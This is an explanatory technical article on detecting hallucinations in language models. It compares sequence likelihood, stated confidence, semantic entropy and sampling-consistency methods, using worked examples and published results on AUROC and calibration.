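# Sequence likelihood and stated confidence as baselines for detecting LLM hallucinations

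## Detecting wrong answers from a model's own uncertainty

Large language models sometimes produce fluent but false text, known as hallucinations. Better training has made hallucinations rarer, but *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) points out that frontier models still get simple factual questions wrong when they work without a search engine. Hallucination detection aims to identify which answers are probably wrong without looking them up. Most detectors give each answer an uncertainty score, which should be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

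The probability the model gave to its own words is the easiest such score to get, because the model has to compute it anyway. Asking the model to state its confidence requires generating only a few more words. Other methods take much more work. Some draw ten or so answers to the same question and compare their meanings, and others train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's hidden states (the internal numbers from which it computes each next word). Most recent research has focused on these more demanding methods, and their published results are often good, but it is much less clear how much they add to the two simpler scores.

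### Why wrong answers tend to have low probability

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question and any text it has produced so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token to add to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw.

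Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits these probabilities to a very large body of text. The training loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is close to zero when the model gave that token a high probability, and large when it put nearly all the probability on a different token. The model therefore minimizes its loss by putting nearly all the probability on one answer where the text settles a question, and by spreading the probability over all the plausible answers where the text leaves the question open.

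In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for a co-author's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. A perfectly fitted model with no information about this person would give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, so any date it produced would have a visibly low probability. It would give a much higher probability to Einstein's birthday, which the training text repeats many times.

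Kalai and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error rate of base models, which have had only pretraining. If a base model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things are true, its error rate on arbitrary facts like these must be at least about the fraction of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20 per cent of the birthdays appear exactly once, we should expect at least 20 per cent of its birthday answers to be wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version of the theorem; the newer one also covers prompts and replies of "I don't know".

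*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect base models to be calibrated. Suppose that on all the questions where a model puts 70 per cent of its probability on one answer, that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. Moving a little probability away from the top answer on those questions would lower the loss, and the change is simple enough that training should already have made it. The paper proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no such change would lower its loss. The argument assumes that pretraining reaches this state, which is a fairly mild assumption.

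Their experiments mostly support this. They ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group was right. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the smallest.

Chat models get further training, usually with rewards for answers that human raters or automatic checkers prefer, and the argument from cross-entropy no longer covers them. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example conversations were reasonably well calibrated, but a third version, trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated. Letting a base model reason at length before answering mathematics questions also caused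 miscalibration, in the opposite direction. The model was underconfident, since its most common answer was almost always right but made up a smaller share of the samples than its accuracy.

### Three formulas and one city

An answer usually has several tokens, so a detector has to combine their probabilities into one number. Write $x$ for the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the $T$ tokens of the answer. The sequence likelihood is the product of the token probabilities, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

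$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Its negative logarithm, the NLL, turns the product into a sum and serves as an uncertainty score. When the answer comes from greedy decoding the score has the name G-NLL. The length-normalized likelihood divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of that average:

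$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Greece?" with the single token "Athens", which has probability 0.62. When asked for a full sentence, it writes "The capital city of Greece is Athens." in eight tokens, including the full stop. "Athens" again has probability 0.62, and the other seven tokens have probability 0.9 each.

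| | "Athens" | Eight-token sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| NLL | 0.48 | 1.22 |
| NLL per token | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Perplexity | 1.61 | 1.16 |

The same fact now has three different scores: 0.48, 1.22 and 0.15. The sentence's raw score of 1.22 makes it look about as doubtful as a one-word answer with probability 0.30. Its normalized score of 0.15 makes it look as safe as a one-word answer with probability 0.86, because normalizing averages the one token that carries the fact with seven that are easy to predict.

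Real outputs show the same length effect. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda et al., 2025) took 2,000 outputs per dataset from Llama 3.1 8B, on translation, news summaries and school mathematics, and fitted a straight line to uncertainty against output length. Uncertainty from the raw sequence probability rose with length, while perplexity, which is meant to remove the effect of length, fell. The paper proposes subtracting the fitted line. This seems clearly right for translation, where quality hardly depended on length. In mathematics, longer solutions were wrong more often, so part of the trend was informative, and the correction restores that part using graded examples. When answers vary in length, the choice between raw and normalized likelihood as a baseline can matter a great deal.

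### Ranking and calibration

The usual metric for a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A detector that always gives the wrong answer the higher score has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose five one-word answers are scored by NLL. The three right answers score 0.20, 0.48 (Athens) and 1.10, and the two wrong ones score 0.80 and 2.00. The AUROC is the fraction of the six wrong-right pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score. The wrong answer at 2.00 scores higher than all three right ones, and the one at 0.80 scores higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the model had given Athens in the eight-token sentence, that answer would have scored 1.22, above the wrong answer at 0.80, and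 rewording this one correct answer would have lowered the AUROC to 4/6, or 0.67.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70 per cent of the answers with 70 per cent confidence are right. A reliability diagram shows this by sorting answers into bins by confidence and plotting the accuracy of each bin. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by their size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so it reflects both calibration and how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

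A detector can be well calibrated but bad at ranking right answers above wrong ones, or the reverse. Yona and colleagues give the example of a system that reports a confidence of 0.6 for every answer and is right 60 per cent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell its wrong answers from its right ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. A system that is wrong half the time, but reports 0.99 for each right answer and 0.95 for each wrong one, has an AUROC of 1. Its calibration is terrible, because none of the answers it rates at 0.95 is right. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Given some labelled examples, one can map 0.95 to a low number and 0.99 to a high one without changing the order, but no remapping can make a constant score rank answers. For reasoning models in high-stakes fields, the benchmark in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*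 (2026) found that the best-calibrated methods were not necessarily the best at identifying correct answers.

Research on detection has mostly settled on AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it because the raw scores have unreliable scales. Models tend to misstate their confidence, and agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values. Both may still rank answers properly, which is what AUROC measures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) objects that ranking alone is harder to interpret and less useful in deployment. A person reading a single answer has nothing to rank it against and wants to know what 0.8 means. That is a fair objection for products, but AUROC seems better for comparing detectors, partly because it allows likelihoods, entropies and stated percentages to be compared despite their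 different scales.

Yona and colleagues report that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, and they simulated how many correct answers a filter would discard at different AUROCs. Their simulated model gets 25 per cent of its answers wrong, and the filter withholds the most uncertain answers until only 5 per cent of the rest are wrong. At an AUROC of 0.71, the filter also discards 52 per cent of the correct answers. At 0.85 it discards about 28 per cent, and the loss drops below 5 per cent only from about 0.95. The exact figures depend on the simulated distribution of scores, but they suggest that a gain of 0.1 in AUROC is worth extra effort and a gain of 0.01 probably isn't.

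### The standard experiment

Nearly all the evidence on detectors comes from variations on one design. Researchers take short-answer questions that have reference answers, from datasets such as TriviaQA (trivia questions), Natural Questions (queries people typed into Google) and SQuAD (questions about passages of text, often asked without the passage in detection studies). The model produces one answer per question to be graded, usually by greedy decoding. Each detector then gives that answer an uncertainty score. Some detectors use only the answer itself, while others draw further samples, which are not graded. A marking rule labels the answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference, and the AUROC measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

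Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, established much of the current design. They used the three datasets above plus one of biomedical questions and one of arithmetic word problems, and asked six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters for answers about a sentence long. They averaged over all 30 combinations of model and dataset to get one main score per detector. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, followed the same pattern with newer models and three datasets, and asked for both short phrases and full sentences.

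The design takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but its main weakness is the rule for marking answers. Some studies mark an answer correct if it shares enough words with the reference, while others ask a second language model to judge. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues found in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) that this choice can change how the detectors rank. The choice of models is also a limitation, because detectors that need token probabilities or hidden states are easiest to test on open models. Most of the results therefore describe systems smaller and older than the ones most people now use.

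### Errors that leave no trace in the probabilities

These methods rely on wrong answers being less probable than right ones, and some are not. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to what they call confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change arbitrarily when someone asks again. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might say KRAS G12C on one run, which is correct, and KRAS G12D on the next. Their claim does not cover cases where a model is consistently wrong because its training data were wrong or its reasoning fails systematically.

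Likelihood can miss errors that a model learned from its training text, because the training loss rewards agreement with that text even where it is wrong. If nine out of ten passages give the same wrong date for an event, a perfectly fitted model assigns that date a probability of about 0.9. Greedy decoding will produce the wrong date, most new samples will repeat it, and its high likelihood will make it look reliable.

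Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the damage. For every wrong greedy answer they drew 15 more samples, and they called the error consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the first answer. They then ran the standard experiment twice, once with only consistent errors as the wrong answers and once with only inconsistent ones, keeping the numbers equal. These are their AUROC values on TriviaQA for two of the four models:

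| Score | Llama 3.1 8B, consistent errors | Llama 3.1 8B, inconsistent errors | Qwen2.5 14B, consistent errors | Qwen2.5 14B, inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| P(True): probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Semantic entropy: spread of meanings over several samples | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
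| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Semantic entropy collapsed almost by definition, since the selection rule chose errors on which the samples agree. The drop in the first row is more informative because the errors were not selected directly by probability, and on Qwen the score fell to chance. Probes held up best; they were trained on labeled examples, and hidden states may contain information that the output probabilities lack.

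Consistent errors may also make up a larger share of all errors as models grow. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors fell sharply as models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, while consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which reduces variation, so some errors they counted as consistent would probably vary under ordinary sampling. Shared misconceptions in the training text may not be the main cause of consistent errors, since Llama 3.1 70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B got consistently wrong.

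A model can give a wrong answer with high probability even when it is able to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model answered correctly every time and put them in slightly different settings, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Some answers were now wrong. For each certainty measure, the researchers chose the cut-off that best separated right from wrong answers, but 10 to 40 per cent of the wrong ones still counted as certain. Instruction tuning made this worse. In Mistral-7B, about a fifth of the wrong answers had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, and in the instruction-tuned version about a fifth had 0.9 or more. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9 to 43 per cent, over more prompts. Simhi and colleagues picked settings that provoke errors, so these shares don't estimate how often this happens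 in ordinary use.

### What a fair comparison has to measure

Consistent errors limit every method that detects wrong answers from uncertainty. Within that limit, an elaborate method should be judged by how much it improves on a simple score set up with equal care, and published comparisons differ in how well they meet that standard. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning and uses length-normalized probabilities of sampled answers. They did not test the plain likelihood of the single greedy answer. Aichberger and colleagues did, without length normalization, and it averaged 0.721, against 0.707 for the best of five sampling methods, each of which used ten extra answers.

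The two sets of averages come from different models, datasets and marking rules, so subtracting one from the other is not valid. The first shows a gain of a tenth of a point from grouping sampled answers by meaning, and the second shows a small loss from using samples instead of the likelihood of one greedy answer. Based on the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a gain of a tenth of a point over a simple score would let a system keep a substantial number of correct answers that it would otherwise have to withhold, and would easily justify ten times the computation where errors have serious consequences. If the gain comes mostly from comparing against a weak version of the simple score, the extra computation improves detection very little.

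## The case for sampling many answers and comparing their meanings

A model can put nearly all its probability on one fact and still spread it over several ways of phrasing that fact. Asked for the capital of Greece, it may divide its probability among "Athens", "It's Athens" and "The capital is Athens". Each wording is then less likely than the three combined, so a detector that uses only the likelihood of the wording produced will overstate the risk of error. Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't help, because the probability is split between whole answers.

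Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with two hypothetical distributions over answers to "What is the capital of France?" In the first, "Paris" has probability 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. In the second, "Paris" has 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Both give "Paris" a likelihood of 0.5, and both have an entropy of 0.94. Entropy, $-\sum p \log p$, is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Yet the first distribution puts only 0.5 on the right city, while the second puts 0.9 on it. Adding up the probabilities of answers that share a meaning before computing the entropy leaves the first at 0.94 and lowers the second to 0.33.

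Kuhn and colleagues call this quantity semantic entropy. For a question $x$ and a group $c$ of answers $s$ with the same meaning, it is

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

Confabulations, the errors this approach is meant to catch, change from one run to the next, so asking the same question again is the most direct test for them.

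### Semantic entropy step by step

The sum runs over every answer the model could give, which is too many to list, so the method uses a sample. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question at a temperature of 1. They drew the answer to be graded at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding.

The next step is to decide which answers mean the same thing. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers count as equivalent if each entails the other. Entailment in one direction is not enough, since "It opened on 1 October 1998" entails "It opened in 1998" but not the reverse. The question must be included with each answer, because "Athens" alone makes no claim. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a model of 1.5 billion parameters trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Farquhar and colleagues mostly prompted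 GPT-3.5 for the same task.

The grouping algorithm takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. If the two answers entail each other, the new answer joins that group; otherwise it starts a new one. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but the algorithm usually needs far fewer comparisons because most questions produce only a few groups.

Suppose the ten answers about Greece come out like this:

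| Wording | Times sampled | Share of wording | Meaning | Share of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Athens" | 3 | 0.3 | Athens | 0.6 |
| "It's Athens" | 2 | 0.2 | Athens | 0.6 |
| "The capital is Athens" | 1 | 0.1 | Athens | 0.6 |
| "Paris" | 3 | 0.3 | Paris | 0.3 |
| "Olympia" | 1 | 0.1 | Olympia | 0.1 |

The entropy over the five wordings is

$$-(0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 1.50 \text{ nats}$$

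and over the three meanings it is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

The exponential of an entropy gives the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. This model's uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among 4.5 equally likely wordings but only 2.5 equally likely meanings. With ten samples, the score ranges from 0, when all answers agree, to $\ln 10 = 2.30$, when no two agree.

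The calculation above is the discrete version of semantic entropy, which counts answers and ignores their likelihoods. It needs only text, so it works on models whose token probabilities are unavailable. The standard version weights each sampled answer by its length-normalized probability, adds up the weights in each group, and rescales the totals to sum to one. If every Athens answer had a per-token probability of 0.9, every Paris answer 0.8 and the Olympia answer 0.6, the shares would become 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07, and the entropy would be 0.83 instead of 0.90. Normalized probabilities are often fairly close together, which may be why Farquhar and colleagues found the two versions performed about equally well.

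The formula also changed between the two papers. As printed in 2023, it was an unweighted average of the groups' negative log-probabilities. On the example, that would give 1.34, because the single Olympia answer would count as much as the six Athens answers. The 2024 version weights each group by its probability, and Farquhar and colleagues report that this gave much better results.

### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

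Kuhn and colleagues tested the idea on OPT, a family of open base models, in sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 from CoQA, whose questions are about a paragraph in the prompt. They counted an answer as right if its word overlap with the reference answer passed a fairly low threshold.

With the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, and the length-normalized entropy of the same samples reached 0.80. On CoQA, the figures were 0.77 and 0.75. Counting the distinct meanings among ten answers gave 0.79 on TriviaQA. The model produced an average of 3.9 different meanings for questions it got wrong and 1.9 for those it got right.

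These gains are small compared with the tenth of a point that Farquhar and colleagues reported a year later. The difference is roughly what we would expect from the paraphrase argument, because TriviaQA answers are mostly a word or two long, which leaves little room for rewording, while the 2024 experiments used whole-sentence answers. But the later paper also used a better formula and a stronger entailment model, and Farquhar and colleagues say that bugs in the 2023 code had made the earlier results much worse than they should have been.

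The 2024 experiments covered chat or instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, with 400 test questions from each of five datasets. GPT-4 marked the answers. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on average for every model family and size. Farquhar and colleagues also tried the discrete version on GPT-4's biographies of 21 moderately famous people. They split the biographies into 150 claims, of which 45 were false, and had GPT-4 write questions that each claim would answer. They then drew three new answers per question and measured the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This beat both asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true and a version of P(True) adapted to the task. The test was small, but it showed that the method could run on a model when only its text output is available.

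The two papers compared semantic entropy with these scores:

| Baseline | Kuhn and colleagues, 2023 | Farquhar and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of sampled answers, ignoring meaning | Raw and length-normalized | Length-normalized |
| P(True) | Yes | Yes |
| Word overlap between samples | Yes | No |
| Difference in likelihood between the two likeliest answers | In an appendix | No |
| Probe on hidden states | No | Yes |
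| Likelihood of the single answer | No | No |

Aichberger and colleagues list both papers among those that overlooked single-answer measures as baselines, and they are right about these two. The 2023 paper came close to testing one. Its appendix takes the two most likely answers from a beam search, which extends several partial answers at once, and subtracts the likelihood of the second from that of the first. This margin had an AUROC of only 0.54 on CoQA with the 13-billion-parameter model. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because it is small when the top two answers are paraphrases of each other, and because it discards the size of the top answer's likelihood. The second reason suggests testing the top answer's likelihood by itself, which they did not do even though they had already computed it. They may have thought it unpromising, because they cite a 2021 study by Jiang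 and colleagues that found only a weak correlation between an answer's likelihood and its correctness.

The benefit of grouping by meaning has also looked smaller in later work. Aichberger and colleagues ran the entropy methods on Llama 3.1 and Falcon Mamba models. Length-normalized entropy averaged 0.689 without grouping and 0.703 with it. For full-sentence answers alone, grouping raised the average over the six models from about 0.56 to 0.59. Grouping still helped, and it helped more for sentences, as the argument predicts, but both gains were well under 0.1. The best of their five sampling methods was the discrete version, although it uses the least information. This suggests most of the useful signal is in how often the samples agree.

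### Checking consistency without token probabilities

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) presents a way to check ChatGPT's answers without token probabilities, which its interface did not provide at the time. The method samples many responses to the same prompt and checks whether the others support the first. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individual people, and sampled 20 more versions of each at a temperature of 1. Human annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences in the original passages and judged 73 per cent at least partly inaccurate.

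SelfCheckGPT scores one sentence at a time, and has five variants that differ in how they compare it with the samples:

- The BERTScore variant finds the most similar sentence in each sample, using a standard measure of similarity between texts.
- The question-answering variant writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers.
- The unigram variant counts how often each token occurs in the samples, and scores the sentence by its rarest token.
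- The entailment variant averages the probability that a sample contradicts the sentence.
- The prompting variant asks a language model, for each sample, whether it supports the sentence, and takes the share of "no" answers.

Manakul and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores the share of sentences in the class being detected, which is 0.73 for inaccurate sentences and 0.27 for accurate ones. The last column is the correlation with human ratings of whole passages.

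| Score | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation on passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.73 | 0.27 | – |
| GPT-3's average token NLL | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3's highest token NLL | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Unigram | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Entailment | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
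| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Aichberger and colleagues count this paper, too, among those without a single-answer baseline, but its table includes two. GPT-3 did give out token probabilities, and Manakul and colleagues used them to score each sentence by the average NLL of its tokens and by the NLL of its least likely token. The second score beat three of the five SelfCheckGPT variants at finding inaccurate sentences. The entailment and prompting variants were clearly better than either likelihood score, so this is an early case of a sampling method beating a single-answer likelihood in a direct comparison. The result doesn't tell us much about short answers, because a sentence in a biography can contain several facts, and neither likelihood score isolates them well.

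SelfCheckGPT and discrete semantic entropy both draw samples, compare their meanings and ignore token probabilities, but they measure slightly different things. In the example of ten answers about Greece, four samples contradict "Athens", so a consistency score of the SelfCheckGPT type would be 0.4 for that answer. For "Paris", it would be 0.7. Discrete semantic entropy is 0.90 in both cases, because it measures how the samples spread, regardless of which answer the user received. The two usually agree in practice, since the greedy answer tends to come from the largest group. When it doesn't, the consistency score seems the better one to use. Aichberger and colleagues define a third measure, the probability of the largest group, which is 0.6 here whichever answer the user saw, but they leave testing it to future work.

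Later methods mostly try to reduce the computation needed for the comparison. *SelfCheck-Eval* includes a module that extends the unigram variant by adding together the counts of words with very similar embeddings, so that a synonym in another sample counts as support. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, replace the samples with one extra answer. They ask the question again, start the reply with a phrase such as "I am not sure but it could be", and check whether the answer changes.

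Joo and colleagues tried four such phrases on two sets of about 1,000 questions. Right answers stayed the same 83 to 90 per cent of the time, and wrong ones 33 to 48 per cent. Using only whether the answer changed to detect errors would give an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 at these rates. That is respectable for a single extra answer, but people judged whether the two answers matched, and an automatic comparison would add errors. Phrases expressing certainty, such as "It must be", worked about as well as those expressing doubt, so the effect probably comes from disturbing the prompt, whatever the phrase means. The model was again GPT-3, and newer chat models may react differently.

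### Objections to the method

Semantic entropy depends on grouping the answers correctly. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of DeBERTa's decisions by hand on each dataset, about 93 per cent were right on TriviaQA and about 95 per cent on CoQA. But a single error can change a score a lot. If the entailment model failed to match "The capital is Athens" with the other five Athens answers, the entropy in the example would rise from 0.90 to 1.17. At a temperature of 1.5, many of the sampled answers were nonsense and only 61 per cent of 100 decisions were right. At that temperature, plain length-normalized entropy beat semantic entropy on CoQA.

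The system of Farquhar and colleagues can wrongly group answers or wrongly separate them. On a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, it put "brain" and "central nervous system" in one group, though only "brain" is correct. On a question about when a television service launched, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. The grouping can also depend on the order in which the algorithm processes the answers, because it compares each new answer with only one member of each group.

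Farquhar and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers match is generally much easier for a model than answering the question, and they advise anyone using the method to check some real examples first. Their claim seems right for short factual answers. The launch date example is harder to fix, because whether a year and a full date count as the same answer depends on what the user wanted to know, and a better entailment model won't always resolve this.

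A sample of ten answers can also be too small. A meaning with a true probability of 0.1 is missing from 35 per cent of such samples, and the estimated entropy is then too low. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) argues that the 2023 paper introduced semantic entropy without a proper theoretical grounding. It derives the measure from the standard treatment of uncertainty in classifiers and proposes generating answers that deliberately differ in meaning, which should help a small sample cover more of the possibilities. Kossen and others instead trained probes to predict semantic entropy from hidden states, which avoids sampling at detection time.

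The most serious objection concerns consistent errors, which Farquhar and colleagues leave out of their claim, though they argue that confabulations are the main kind of error. Semantic entropy beat their probe, with an average AUROC of 0.790 against 0.687, even though a probe could in principle catch other kinds of error too. This is weak evidence for their argument, since they trained the probe on only 400 questions per dataset, which alone may explain its poor result. In the later experiment by Tan and colleagues, probes detected consistent errors far better than semantic entropy did. The share of errors that are confabulations probably varies with the model and the questions, so anyone using the method has to measure it.

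### Measuring degrees of similarity

Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision on every pair of answers, which works less well as answers get longer. Two sentences that agree on the main point but differ on a detail end up in separate groups, just as two unrelated sentences do. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) found that newer models have this problem even on standard question sets. Llama 3.1 8B gave answers averaging 4.1 words, against 2.3 for Llama 2 7B. On SQuAD, the number of groups rose with answer length, with a rank correlation of 0.83. When ten sampled answers all fall into separate groups, discrete semantic entropy is always 2.30, so it can't distinguish one such set of answers from another.

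The correlation alone doesn't show that the grouping is wrong, because models may write longer answers to questions they are less sure of, and those answers should fall into more groups. Farquhar and colleagues got good results on whole sentences using GPT-3.5 to judge entailment, so a stronger entailment model may solve part of the problem.

Nguyen and colleagues drop the groups and use a similarity score $f$ for every pair of answers. For each of the $n$ sampled answers, they rescale its similarity to every sample, itself included, and add up the results:

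$$S_i = \sum_{j} e^{f(a_i,\,a_j)/\tau}$$

Their measure is the negative average of the logarithms of these sums:

$$\mathrm{SNNE}(x) = -\frac{\ln S_1 + \dots + \ln S_n}{n}$$

The sum $S_i$ is large when answer $i$ has close neighbours among the samples, so the score is low when most answers have close neighbours. The constant $\tau$ controls how much the closest neighbours dominate the sum. Similarity can be measured by word overlap, an entailment model, or the cosine between sentence embeddings.

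Suppose ten answers all differ in wording and the entailment model puts each in its own group. In one case, any two answers have a similarity of 0.9, and in another, 0.1. Each answer has a similarity of 1 with itself. With $\tau = 1$, the score is −3.21 in the first case and −2.54 in the second, so the less similar answers rank as more uncertain. Discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 in both cases. The negative values don't affect the AUROC.

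Discrete semantic entropy is a special case of the new measure. If $e^{f/\tau}$ is $1/n$ for two answers in the same group and zero otherwise, the sum $S_i$ is the share of samples in answer $i$'s group. In the Greek example, this share is 0.6 for six of the answers, 0.3 for three and 0.1 for one, and the average negative logarithm is again 0.90. Nguyen and colleagues prove the general result, and a matching one for the version that uses token probabilities. The new measure can therefore do at least as well as the old one with a well-chosen similarity function, but the proof doesn't guarantee that an ordinary embedding model is a good choice.

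In their experiments, the new measure beat semantic entropy on average over five question-answering datasets, with both Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3-mini. It also did better on summaries and translations. The advantage on questions was larger where the samples had formed many groups, which supports their explanation. But replacing groups with graded similarities doesn't always help. One version of kernel language entropy, an earlier method that also uses graded similarities, came second on Llama 3.1 among the methods that use token probabilities, while a version that uses only text did worse than discrete semantic entropy.

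The new measure still needs about ten samples, and Nguyen and colleagues tested it only on single-sentence outputs. Mathematical expressions and code would need a different similarity function. The comparison methods Nguyen and colleagues list include P(True), word overlap between samples, several graph measures, and entropy measures that do and don't account for meaning, but not the likelihood of the greedy answer.

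## The case for the likelihood of a single answer

Nobody can compute the entropy of a language model's answers exactly, so methods that rely on it have to sample answers. Aichberger and colleagues question whether entropy is the right quantity to estimate. In a paper first posted in December 2024 and published in revised form at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, they show that entropy follows from one way of scoring forecasts, while another standard way leads to a measure that depends on a single answer.

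### From scoring rules to uncertainty measures

A scoring rule takes a probability forecast and the outcome that occurred, and returns a penalty. The rule is proper if forecasters can't expect to do better by reporting probabilities other than the ones they believe. For a forecast $p$ and an outcome $y'$, the logarithmic score is

$$S_{\log}(p, y') = -\log p(y')$$

and the zero-one score is

$$S_{0\text{-}1}(p, y') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y' \text{ is the most likely answer under } p \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

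Suppose a forecast gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. If the outcome is "Rome", the logarithmic penalty is 0.92 and the zero-one penalty is 1. If the outcome is "Paris", the penalties are 0.69 and 0.

To get an uncertainty measure, we treat the model's distribution as a forecast of its own answers. We draw an answer from the model, score the distribution against it, and average the penalty over every answer the model could give. Under the logarithmic score the average is the entropy:

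$$\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,\bigl(-\log p(y' \mid x)\bigr) = H$$

Under the zero-one score, the penalty is 0 when the draw is the most likely answer $y^*$, which happens with probability $p(y^* \mid x)$, and 1 the rest of the time:

$$p(y^* \mid x)\cdot 0 + \bigl(1 - p(y^* \mid x)\bigr)\cdot 1 = 1 - p(y^* \mid x)$$

In the example, the entropy is 0.94 and the second measure is 0.5. The entropy depends on the probabilities of all possible answers, while the second measure depends on the probability of only one.

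(The first version of the paper defined the zero-one score as $1 - p(y')$ for the most likely answer and 0 for all others. Its expected value is $p(y^*)(1 - p(y^*))$, which is not the measure that Aichberger and colleagues used. The published version has the definition above.)

The two measures can rank two questions differently by risk. For example, a model might give two possible years for the opening of one bridge, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. For a second bridge, it might give one year a probability of 0.60 and spread the remaining 0.40 evenly over 40 other years.

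| | First bridge | Second bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.69 | 2.15 |
| One minus the probability of the top answer | 0.45 | 0.40 |

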